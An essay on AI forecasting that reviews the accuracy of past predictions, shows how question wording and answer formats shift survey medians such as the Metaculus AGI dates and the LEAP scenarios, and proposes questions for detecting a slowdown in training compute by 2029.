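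Forecasters could not have estimated a better slope from earlier scores on the test, because none were above the floor. They could have learned from other benchmarks that rapid saturation was possible, but not when it would begin. For a new benchmark, a forecast that gives substantial probability to both ends of the scale is more realistic than a narrow range around any curve.

### Better forecasters or a favourable year

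The AI Digest medians were far more accurate than the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, but their respondents had an easier task. They were forecasting about a year ahead, while the persuasion tournament's questions covered two years or more. They had also seen scores on earlier benchmarks approach the maximum, and they were shown starting scores.

The forecasters were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. People with these views would tend to forecast high scores in any year, so they would look skilful in a year of rapid progress. The benchmarks also favoured high forecasts, since they mostly tested programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming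 and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the rest but scored slightly worse, though the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39). If short timelines were the whole explanation, these respondents should have scored better. The test is limited because most of the others also expected these machines fairly soon, so it can't show how a group that expected them in 2080 would have done.

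The 2026 forecasts make it likely that much of the accuracy of the 2025 medians was due to the particular year. Cotra did very well in the 2025 survey by expecting fast progress. For 2026, Cotra adjusted the long-run trend upwards, but within two months found the resulting forecast too low. The panel, a broader group, gave medians below even METR's slowest trend. Forecasters may still have learned something since 2022, and the panel's question remains open until the end of the year.

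A forecaster can use past errors to set the width of a range. The largest miss in the AI Digest survey was about 1.0 in logits. An error of that size in either direction gives a range of 27 to 73 percent around a median of 50 percent, and 77 to 96 percent around a median of 90 percent. Hypermind's forecast for MATH missed by 1.9 logits, which would give a range of 13 to 87 percent around a median of 50 percent.

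## How the wording of a question changes the median answer

Two questions about the same trend can get different medians because they are about different events, so a forecaster who answers them differently may be consistent. Wording can also bias people's answers when the event stays the same. Readers can spot a difference in the event by comparing the resolution criteria, but a bias is harder to find because it shows up only when someone puts both versions to similar groups of people.

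### Changing the event

The earlier illustrative forecast, in which training compute grows fivefold a year with a fairly wide error range, shows how much the answer depends on which event the question asks about. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row of this table.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Compute grows less than 8× in a given two-year period | 22% |
| Compute grows less than 2× in that period | 5% |
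| Compute grows less than 32× in that period | 56% |
| Growth is below 2.8× in a given year | 28% |
| Growth averages below 2.8× a year over five years | 15% |
| Compute grows less than 8× in at least one of two consecutive two-year periods | 37% |
| Spending on compute grows less than 8× in a given two-year period | 36% |
| Effective compute grows less than 8× in that period | 1% |

The first, fourth and fifth rows have the same threshold rate, 2.8× a year, but the probability falls from 28 to 15 percent as the period lengthens because fast and slow years partly cancel out. The same person's forecast could therefore be reported as either a 28 percent or a 15 percent chance of a slowdown.

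Allowing a second period raises the probability, and letting the interval start on any day, as in the 2019 Metaculus questions, raises it further.

The last two rows change the unit. If compute per dollar improves 1.35× a year, fivefold growth in compute needs only 3.7× growth in spending. If algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15×. A threshold that suits one unit can therefore be nearly meaningless in another. Both rows assume that the yearly scatter is the same as for compute, which is only a guess. The relationship between units can also change. If a chip shortage doubled prices and companies kept their budgets, the answer to a question about dollars would stay the same, but the compute they bought would fall by half.

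### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Their criteria differ a good deal, but people often quote either one as "the Metaculus date for AGI".

The question about a "weakly general" system has easier criteria. A single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the math section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about a "general" system also requires a Turing test, plus robotic skills and high scores on MMLU and the programming benchmark APPS, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI.

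Anthony (2020) opened the first question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the page displayed both medians in late October 2025. The later figures come from an undated Metaculus listing made after mid-May 2026, when each question had at least 1,800 forecasters.

| Snapshot | Weakly general | General | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
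| After mid-May 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The median for the weakly general question moved by six weeks, while the median for the second question moved by more than two and a half years. Most of that second change came after 26 February 2026, when a copy of the page saved by Longterm Wiki still showed a median of April 2033. Anyone who followed only the weakly general question would have concluded that forecasters had learned almost nothing in those months.

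Part of the contrast arises because a median less than two years away can't move much earlier and tends to drift later as time passes without the event. The range covering the middle half of the forecasts for a general system also narrowed, from about 17 years to less than nine.

The harder question requires a working robot as well as language skills, which is a good reason to expect a later date, so the gap between the medians isn't evidence of bias. However, the harder question doesn't require the Atari game, so a system could in principle meet its criteria first. Neither date is a forecast of when AI could replace workers, because a system might meet every criterion and still be unable to do that.

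News reports tend to drop these details. The date in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* came from the question about weakly general AI, whose median in 2023 was January 2026. The word "weak" appears in the article but not in the headline. The question was still open after January 2026.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers need to ask about the same event and assign the wording at random to find a bias caused by wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues did this in an October 2023 survey for AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, responded.

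One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used the machines. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach each one. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the chance that it would happen within each one. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

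In all, 1,714 people answered. Asking for probabilities instead of years doubled the time the averaged curve took to reach 50 percent, from 17 years to 34, although the event was the same.

If the event is equally likely to happen each year until it does, a median of 17 years implies an 18 percent chance within five years, and a median of 34 years implies a 10 percent chance.

The effect went in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. Their published median of 2047, 24 years after the survey, is therefore a compromise between two groups whose answers differed mostly because the question was worded differently.

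This may be because asking when the chance will reach 90 percent suggests that it eventually will. Respondents could write "never", but only by rejecting that premise. Someone asked for probabilities at fixed dates can give a low one for every date.

### All tasks or all occupations

A second comparison in the same surveys showed a much larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table gives the year in which each averaged forecast reached 50 percent, with the number of respondents in brackets.

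| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) first reported the gap, using the 2016 survey, in which the median forecast for full automation of labour was 122 years away.

If doing every task and doing every occupation are the same event, the gap comes entirely from the wording. An occupation seems to be either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. On that reading, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents put it about seven decades later.

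The argument for two events is that a job may involve more than its separate tasks. A surgeon, for example, has to decide what to do next, cope with surprises and take responsibility for the result. But deciding and coping are also tasks, and a respondent who took "every task" literally would have counted them. The disagreement is about whether respondents read the phrase that way.

The two versions also differed in other ways. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the version about occupations, before giving a date for all jobs, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought about physical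 work, or about actual adoption, only when the question mentioned occupations.

The comparison shows that the differences between the questions together changed the answers, but not which difference was responsible. Separating the causes would take more versions, such as one about occupations without the list of examples. Based on the logic of the questions, I think wording has a large effect, but the 69-year gap doesn't isolate it.

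Measuring the disagreement in years also makes it look bigger than it is. The 2023 forecasts reached 10 percent only ten years apart, in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. The forecast for tasks then took 20 years to reach 50 percent, while the one for occupations took 79. When a curve rises that slowly, a shift of five percentage points in people's probabilities moves the median date by about a decade. Respondents who were given fixed periods also gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so for many of them a date like 2116 comes from a curve fitted to their answers.

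No later survey appears to have repeated either comparison. In late 2025, a researcher on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel said the panel was running its own framing tests and would publish the results.

### Answer bins, limits and starting values

The answer format can also bias answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people divided their probability among a list of options, and their answers were biased towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by treating the options as equally likely and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

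A simple version of this is a weighted average. If an outcome covers k of the n bins, and w is the weight on equal shares:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n

If w is 0.3 (an invented value), the forecaster who believes there is a 22 percent chance of less than 8× growth in two years would state a 23 percent chance when the bins are below 8×, 8× to 32×, 32× to 128× and above 128×. The same forecaster would state a 38 percent chance when the bins are below 2×, 2× to 4×, 4× to 8× and above 8×. A survey designer who is worried about a slowdown, and so divides the low end finely, would find more people who seem to expect one.

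A limited answer range can have a similar effect. Suppose a question about the same two years stops at 55× and forecasters must place all their probability below that limit. The illustrative forecast puts 30 percent above 55×. Spreading that 30 percent proportionally over the permitted range would lower the median from 25× to 14×.

Metaculus partly avoids this problem by letting forecasters put probability outside a question's range. The range for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* runs from March 2020 to January 2200, and in one snapshot only 2 percent of the probability fell after the end date, so the limit hardly affected the median. The $1 billion limit on the training-cost question matters far more, because forecasters expected costs near or above it.

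Examples can also change answers, especially about unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of various rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who didn't. Answers about the chance of zero compute growth for three years could be similarly sensitive to examples, though people with quantitative training may be less affected.

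Outdated starting figures are a more ordinary problem. The AI Digest survey for 2025 gave respondents a starting figure for AI companies' revenue. The results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* imply that the median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. If revenue grows fivefold a year, a figure that is five months old is too low by about the same factor. An outdated starting figure could in principle explain the whole error. But no comparison group received a newer figure, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the starting figure and how much from underestimating growth.

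None of these experiments tested questions about growth in training compute. The bias may well run in the same direction for those questions, but readers have no measured effect to use in correcting a compute forecast.

### The dispute over the panel's three scenarios

A dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel arose because the question and the published result were about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

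*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) originally reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake.

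A share of the panel isn't a probability, so someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panellists will choose "slow" and someone who is 99 percent sure of it would both enter 30. Likewise, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote isn't giving the candidate a 55 percent chance of winning.

titotal works through an example with a panel of 57. An expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 49 panellists will recognise it, and if it doesn't, about 11 will choose "rapid" anyway. The institute scores these forecasts by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people. That is 35 percent of the panel, far above the expert's 23 percent. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be the more likely outcome of 11 people, or about 20 percent.

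The calculation also runs backwards. Let a be the share who would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and b the share who would choose it otherwise:

implied probability = (forecast share − b) / (a − b)

If a is 90 percent and b is 20 percent, the reported 23 percent implies a 4 percent chance of rapid progress. If b is 10 percent instead, it implies a 16 percent chance. If panellists misread the question and entered their own probability of rapid progress, the 23 percent is that probability.

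Some panellists probably misread the question, which filled three and a half pages with its scenarios and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering the wrong question. The institute's researchers mixed up the versions too. A footnote in their report described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

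The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the question's design. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. The researchers also trust the panel more than any one member. A panellist who would call any outcome rapid can still usefully forecast how the others will vote. Finally, this was one of 18 questions, and the researchers argued that the report's five main findings had other support.

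titotal accepted that the error didn't undermine the whole report, but thought the question was a key one because few others were about AI progress in general. The point about scoring is a good reason to ask for the panel's votes. It isn't a reason to leave out the direct question, and titotal proposed asking both. One answer can't separate a panellist's view of AI from their view of the panel.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already describes a lot of progress, and that the survey offered no option for less. The label "slow" may have led people to treat that scenario as the minimum. One of the researchers replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. More scenarios would also have made a long survey longer.

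The reply addresses the logic of the options but not the pull towards equal shares. The average expert expected 28 percent of the panel to choose "slow" and 23 percent to choose "rapid". With the same invented weight of 0.3, adding a fourth option for even less progress would have raised the total for the two slowest options to 33 percent and lowered "rapid" to about 20 percent. This change is modest, and probably smaller than the effect of confusing shares with probabilities.

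The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the scenarios differently. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14 percent on average. This is a probability, but of the panel's verdict rather than of rapid progress itself. If the panel had a 10 percent chance of wrongly choosing the rapid scenario and a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, 14 percent would imply only a 5 percent chance of rapid progress. In a survey wave published in June 2026, the institute also asked when a rapid scenario would arrive.

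An abridged version of the economic survey went to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in February 2026, which allows a rough comparison:

| Median for each scenario | Economic survey, 121 experts | Panel, 231 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 24% |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% |
| Rapid | 10% | 20% |

The panel's median for rapid progress was twice as high, but this doesn't show that the survey form caused the difference. Economists made up 57 percent of the experts in the first survey and 23 percent of those on the panel. The first survey also began in October 2025, four months before the panel's, and AI advanced in between. Among economists alone, the medians were still 10 and 20 percent, so the mix of professions can't fully explain the difference. The experts weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys, so timing, recruitment and survey length could all have contributed.

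## How to write a question that detects a real slowdown

A question about a slowdown is useful if its answer depends mainly on whether growth has slowed. Many questions fail this test because events that have little to do with the trend can also determine their answers.

For example, a forecaster could answer the 2019 Metaculus question about 32× growth in two years mostly by estimating how often anyone runs a very large experiment. Chip prices, budgets and the difficulty of spreading training over more chips decide whether the trend can last, but they hardly affected the answer. People who worked on AI questions for Metaculus pointed this out the same year.

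A rough calculation shows how little a Yes would reveal. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that growth has slowed to 2.5× a year, and that otherwise it is still 5×. With the same yearly scatter as in the earlier examples (0.4 OOM), the answers for one two-year period would change that 30 percent as follows:

| Question: is growth over two years below... | Chance of Yes at 5× a year | Chance of Yes at 2.5× a year | Probability of a slowdown after Yes | After No |
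|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×? | 3% | 19% | 76% | 26% |
| 8×? | 19% | 58% | 56% | 18% |
| 32×? | 58% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

A Yes at 32× is weak evidence of a slowdown because it is likely with or without one. A Yes at 2× is much stronger evidence, but most slowdowns of this size would not produce a Yes. The 2019 questions also counted any two-year interval, which makes a Yes more likely on an unchanged trend and therefore even weaker evidence.

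Some current questions have badly placed thresholds too. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks about a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Grok 4 had already used half that much compute, so growth of only 1.4× a year, a severe slowdown, would be enough for a Yes.

The largest run is also an unreliable measure of total training compute, because its share of the total varies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, calculate that GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent of the compute used to train notable models released in 2020, while Minerva accounted for 15 percent in 2022. If total training compute grew 25-fold in two years and the largest run's share fell from 46 to 15 percent, the largest run would grow only 8-fold.

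### The annulled question

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked about a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. The community median was 90 percent, but Metaculus annulled the question.

Metaculus gives no reason on the page. One possible cause is that the government lost its source of information. The 2023 executive order on AI had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A separate Metaculus question on whether the order would be revoked or materially amended, *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), resolved Yes the same day. Without the reporting rule, the government had no obvious occasion to deem that any model had passed the threshold.

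The forecasters were probably right about the compute. By April 2025, estimates put two public models above 10^26 FLOP, according to Kumar and Manning. The question may have failed because it depended on a government finding, and the new president revoked the order behind that finding. Metaculus users had given the order an 89 percent chance of being revoked or amended, so the risk was visible in advance. A second source in the resolution criteria could have prevented the failure.

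### Undisclosed runs

RAND's question has such a backup. It relies first on developers' statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, and on outside experts if Epoch AI stops estimating. But all three depend on some information being available. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies.

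More than a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the most training compute of any model in Epoch AI's summary, although developers had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could do that many every month. This amounts to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, enough to match Grok 4 in under six weeks. Either nobody used such a site for a much larger run, or somebody did and kept the figure private, and a question about the public record would resolve the same way in both cases.

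RAND's rules also accept any estimate, regardless of how confident Epoch AI is in it. A "speculative" figure of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would settle the question, even though the true value could be below 10^26. RAND will also void the question if it learns that a model published before the question opened had already used 10^27 FLOP. That is fair to the forecasters, but a late disclosure could leave their forecasts unscored.

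### When compute moves out of the final run

Training compute may also fall because developers are using their chips differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. According to Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

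Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. New reasoning techniques then made it possible to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the final training run costs about a ninth as much. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

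This saving can't be repeated indefinitely. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and from then on each further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its old trend, at least for a while.

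OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, has since provided figures for pretraining alone. It reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss in scaling laws. This fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may explain part of the flat stretch. Still, a question about pretraining progress would have indicated a stall in years when reasoning models were advancing fast.

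A slowdown could also be deliberate. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they can monitor their models better. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A voluntary slowdown would be a real change in the trend, but forecasts based on chips, power and money would miss it.

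### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to ask about several thresholds or ask for a full distribution. We would learn much more about a slowdown from a No at 10^28 FLOP than from a Yes at 10^27. But extra thresholds don't help if the quantity is badly chosen, and their spacing can bias the answers.

Measuring growth over a longer period makes a change of rate easier to see. If the error on a compute estimate is a factor of k, a slowdown produces a gap of that size after:

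years = log(k) ÷ log(old growth rate ÷ new growth rate)

| Error on the estimate | Slowdown from 5× to 2.5× | Slowdown from 5× to 3.6× |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 ("confident") | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Factor of 10 ("likely") | 3.3 years | 7.0 years |
| Factor of 31 ("speculative") | 5.0 years | 10.5 years |

A question that resolves in 2029 can therefore detect a halving of the growth rate, but it will probably miss the smaller slowdown if the estimates are poor. A rolling measure, such as growth over the previous three years reported every December, gives an answer each year. But consecutive answers share two of their three years, so two low answers in a row are not independent evidence of a slowdown.

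Physical measures are harder to hide. Epoch AI puts the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at 1.3 to 2.2 million H100 equivalents, a much narrower range than for most training runs. The choice of unit matters, however, because if the latest yearly growth in the world's AI chips continued for three years, capacity to run AI agents would rise 97-fold but peak operations only 18-fold. The agent figure is also theoretical. In a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved about half the calculated throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

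The choice of physical measure also matters. Chip sales are a loose guide to frontier training because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. The size of the largest data centre is a closer guide, but that record rises in jumps, and Epoch AI expects a pause of over a year after Colossus 2. The total capacity that the leading developers use is steadier, but it includes inference, so it can keep growing while training slows.

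Expert panels can settle questions that no dataset covers, such as whether a developer could have trained a larger model if it had tried, even if nobody runs the experiment. But panels take time and money, and forecasters end up predicting the panel's opinion, as in the dispute over the three scenarios. RAND limits both problems by using experts only when the data run out.

Shared definitions save question writers from having to define the same terms each time. Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that "FLOP" doesn't specify the numerical precision or whether a combined multiply-and-add counts once or twice. Measuring compute in dollars is no clearer, because if a company raises $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft, then pays it back to them for chips and a data centre, it is hard to say what the compute cost. Definitions should have version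 numbers, so that improving the wording doesn't change questions that are already open.

A fixed list of leading labs can also go out of date. Sempere defines a "leading lab" as one that has, within the last two years, done a run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. This lets newcomers in, but it requires knowing how large the largest run is. Relative definitions can also miss a slowdown. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, so we would learn little from counting them about how fast the largest run is growing.

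Sempere also recommends bundles of overlapping questions for vague concepts, but warns that they take more resources and can be dull to forecast. For compute, they seem worth the extra resources because one number can't distinguish a slowdown from a change of method. Forecasters can then use conditional questions to link compute to ability, estimating how likely slow progress is if compute slows and if it doesn't. Only one condition will come true, so half of the forecasts can't be scored. A large difference between the two estimates also doesn't prove that compute causes progress, since better algorithms could reduce the need for large runs.

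### A set of questions for 2029

The three questions below cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Forecasters give a full distribution for each, and the last column defines a "low" answer.

| Question | Quantity | Source | If recent rates continue | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Training runs | Each developer's largest run published in 2028, divided by its largest published in 2025; geometric mean of these ratios | Epoch AI's database of AI models | 125× | Below 40× |
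| B. Total capacity | Capacity the five used at the end of 2028, divided by capacity at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI's data on chip users, in H100 equivalents by peak operations | 18× to 64× | Below 8× |
| C. Ability | Best score at the end of 2028 minus best score at the end of 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 42 points | Below 30 points |

The following rules apply:

- Training compute covers pretraining and post-training of the released model, including the attempts it generates during reinforcement learning. It excludes experiments and the compute of other models that wrote its training data. Each addition or multiplication counts once, at any precision.
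- A uses only estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely", and none that it derived from benchmark scores. At least three developers need such estimates for both years. Otherwise A resolves as "too few estimates", which forecasters can assign a probability to beforehand.
- All three questions resolve on 30 June 2029, from the latest version of each dataset. The same version supplies both years' figures, so a change of method affects both. For C, the resolver rescales the index if necessary to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart.
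- If Epoch AI has stopped publishing a dataset, three outside estimators named in advance apply the same definitions, and their median counts. If they can't produce a figure, the question resolves as "too few estimates".

The threshold for A lies between 16×, the ratio that 2.5× growth would produce, and 125×, the ratio that fivefold growth would produce. If runs stop getting longer but nothing else changes, the ratio would be about 45×, just above the threshold. For OpenAI, the 2025 figure would come from GPT-4.5, not the smaller GPT-5.

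Averaging several developers makes A less sensitive to one unusual project or one bad estimate. With "confident" estimates, the ratio could be off by a factor of 4.7 for one developer, but by 2.4 for three if their errors are independent. Errors that affect every estimate equally, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation, cancel out in the ratio. If averaging also cuts the yearly scatter from 0.4 to 0.25 OOM, which is a guess, a low answer would raise a 30 percent probability of a slowdown to 74 percent, and a high one would lower it to 8 percent. With the 32× question, the corresponding probabilities were 40 and 10 percent.

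For B, the threshold is about 49 million H100 equivalents, up from 6.1 million. That means doubling every year, which is slower than either OpenAI's recent growth or the world's. For C, the threshold is midway between the gains at 14 points a year and at the older rate of 6.

| A | B | C | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A broad slowdown |
| Low | Low | High | Compute slowed, but better algorithms made up for it |
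| Low | High | High | A change of method, with compute moving to experiments or inference |
| Low | High | Low | Compute went to serving users, or extra research brought little |
| High | High | Low | Compute kept growing but brought smaller gains |
| Too few estimates | High | High | A lack of disclosure, with no sign of a slowdown |
| Too few estimates | Low | Low | A slowdown that the public figures for training runs don't show |

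Forecasters should also give a probability for each row, because separate forecasts for A, B and C don't determine how likely each combination is. If A has a 40 percent chance of being low and B a 30 percent chance, the chance that both are low could be anything from zero to 30 percent. Conditional forecasts, such as the chance that C is low if A is low, can also be calculated from the row probabilities, which avoids separate questions that would be annulled if the condition weren't met.

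Before opening the set, the writer should check that at least three of the five developers have usable figures for 2025, and widen the list if they don't. The writer could also add a yes-or-no question on whether at least two of the five will publicly commit to a limit on training by the end of 2028, since a deliberate pause would otherwise look like a shortage of money or chips.

A temporary pause could still be mistaken for a lasting slowdown. If growth stopped for one year and was fivefold in the other two, A would come out at 25×, which counts as low. Asking A again for runs published in 2029 would help tell the two apart, because growth that year should return to about 5× after a pause.
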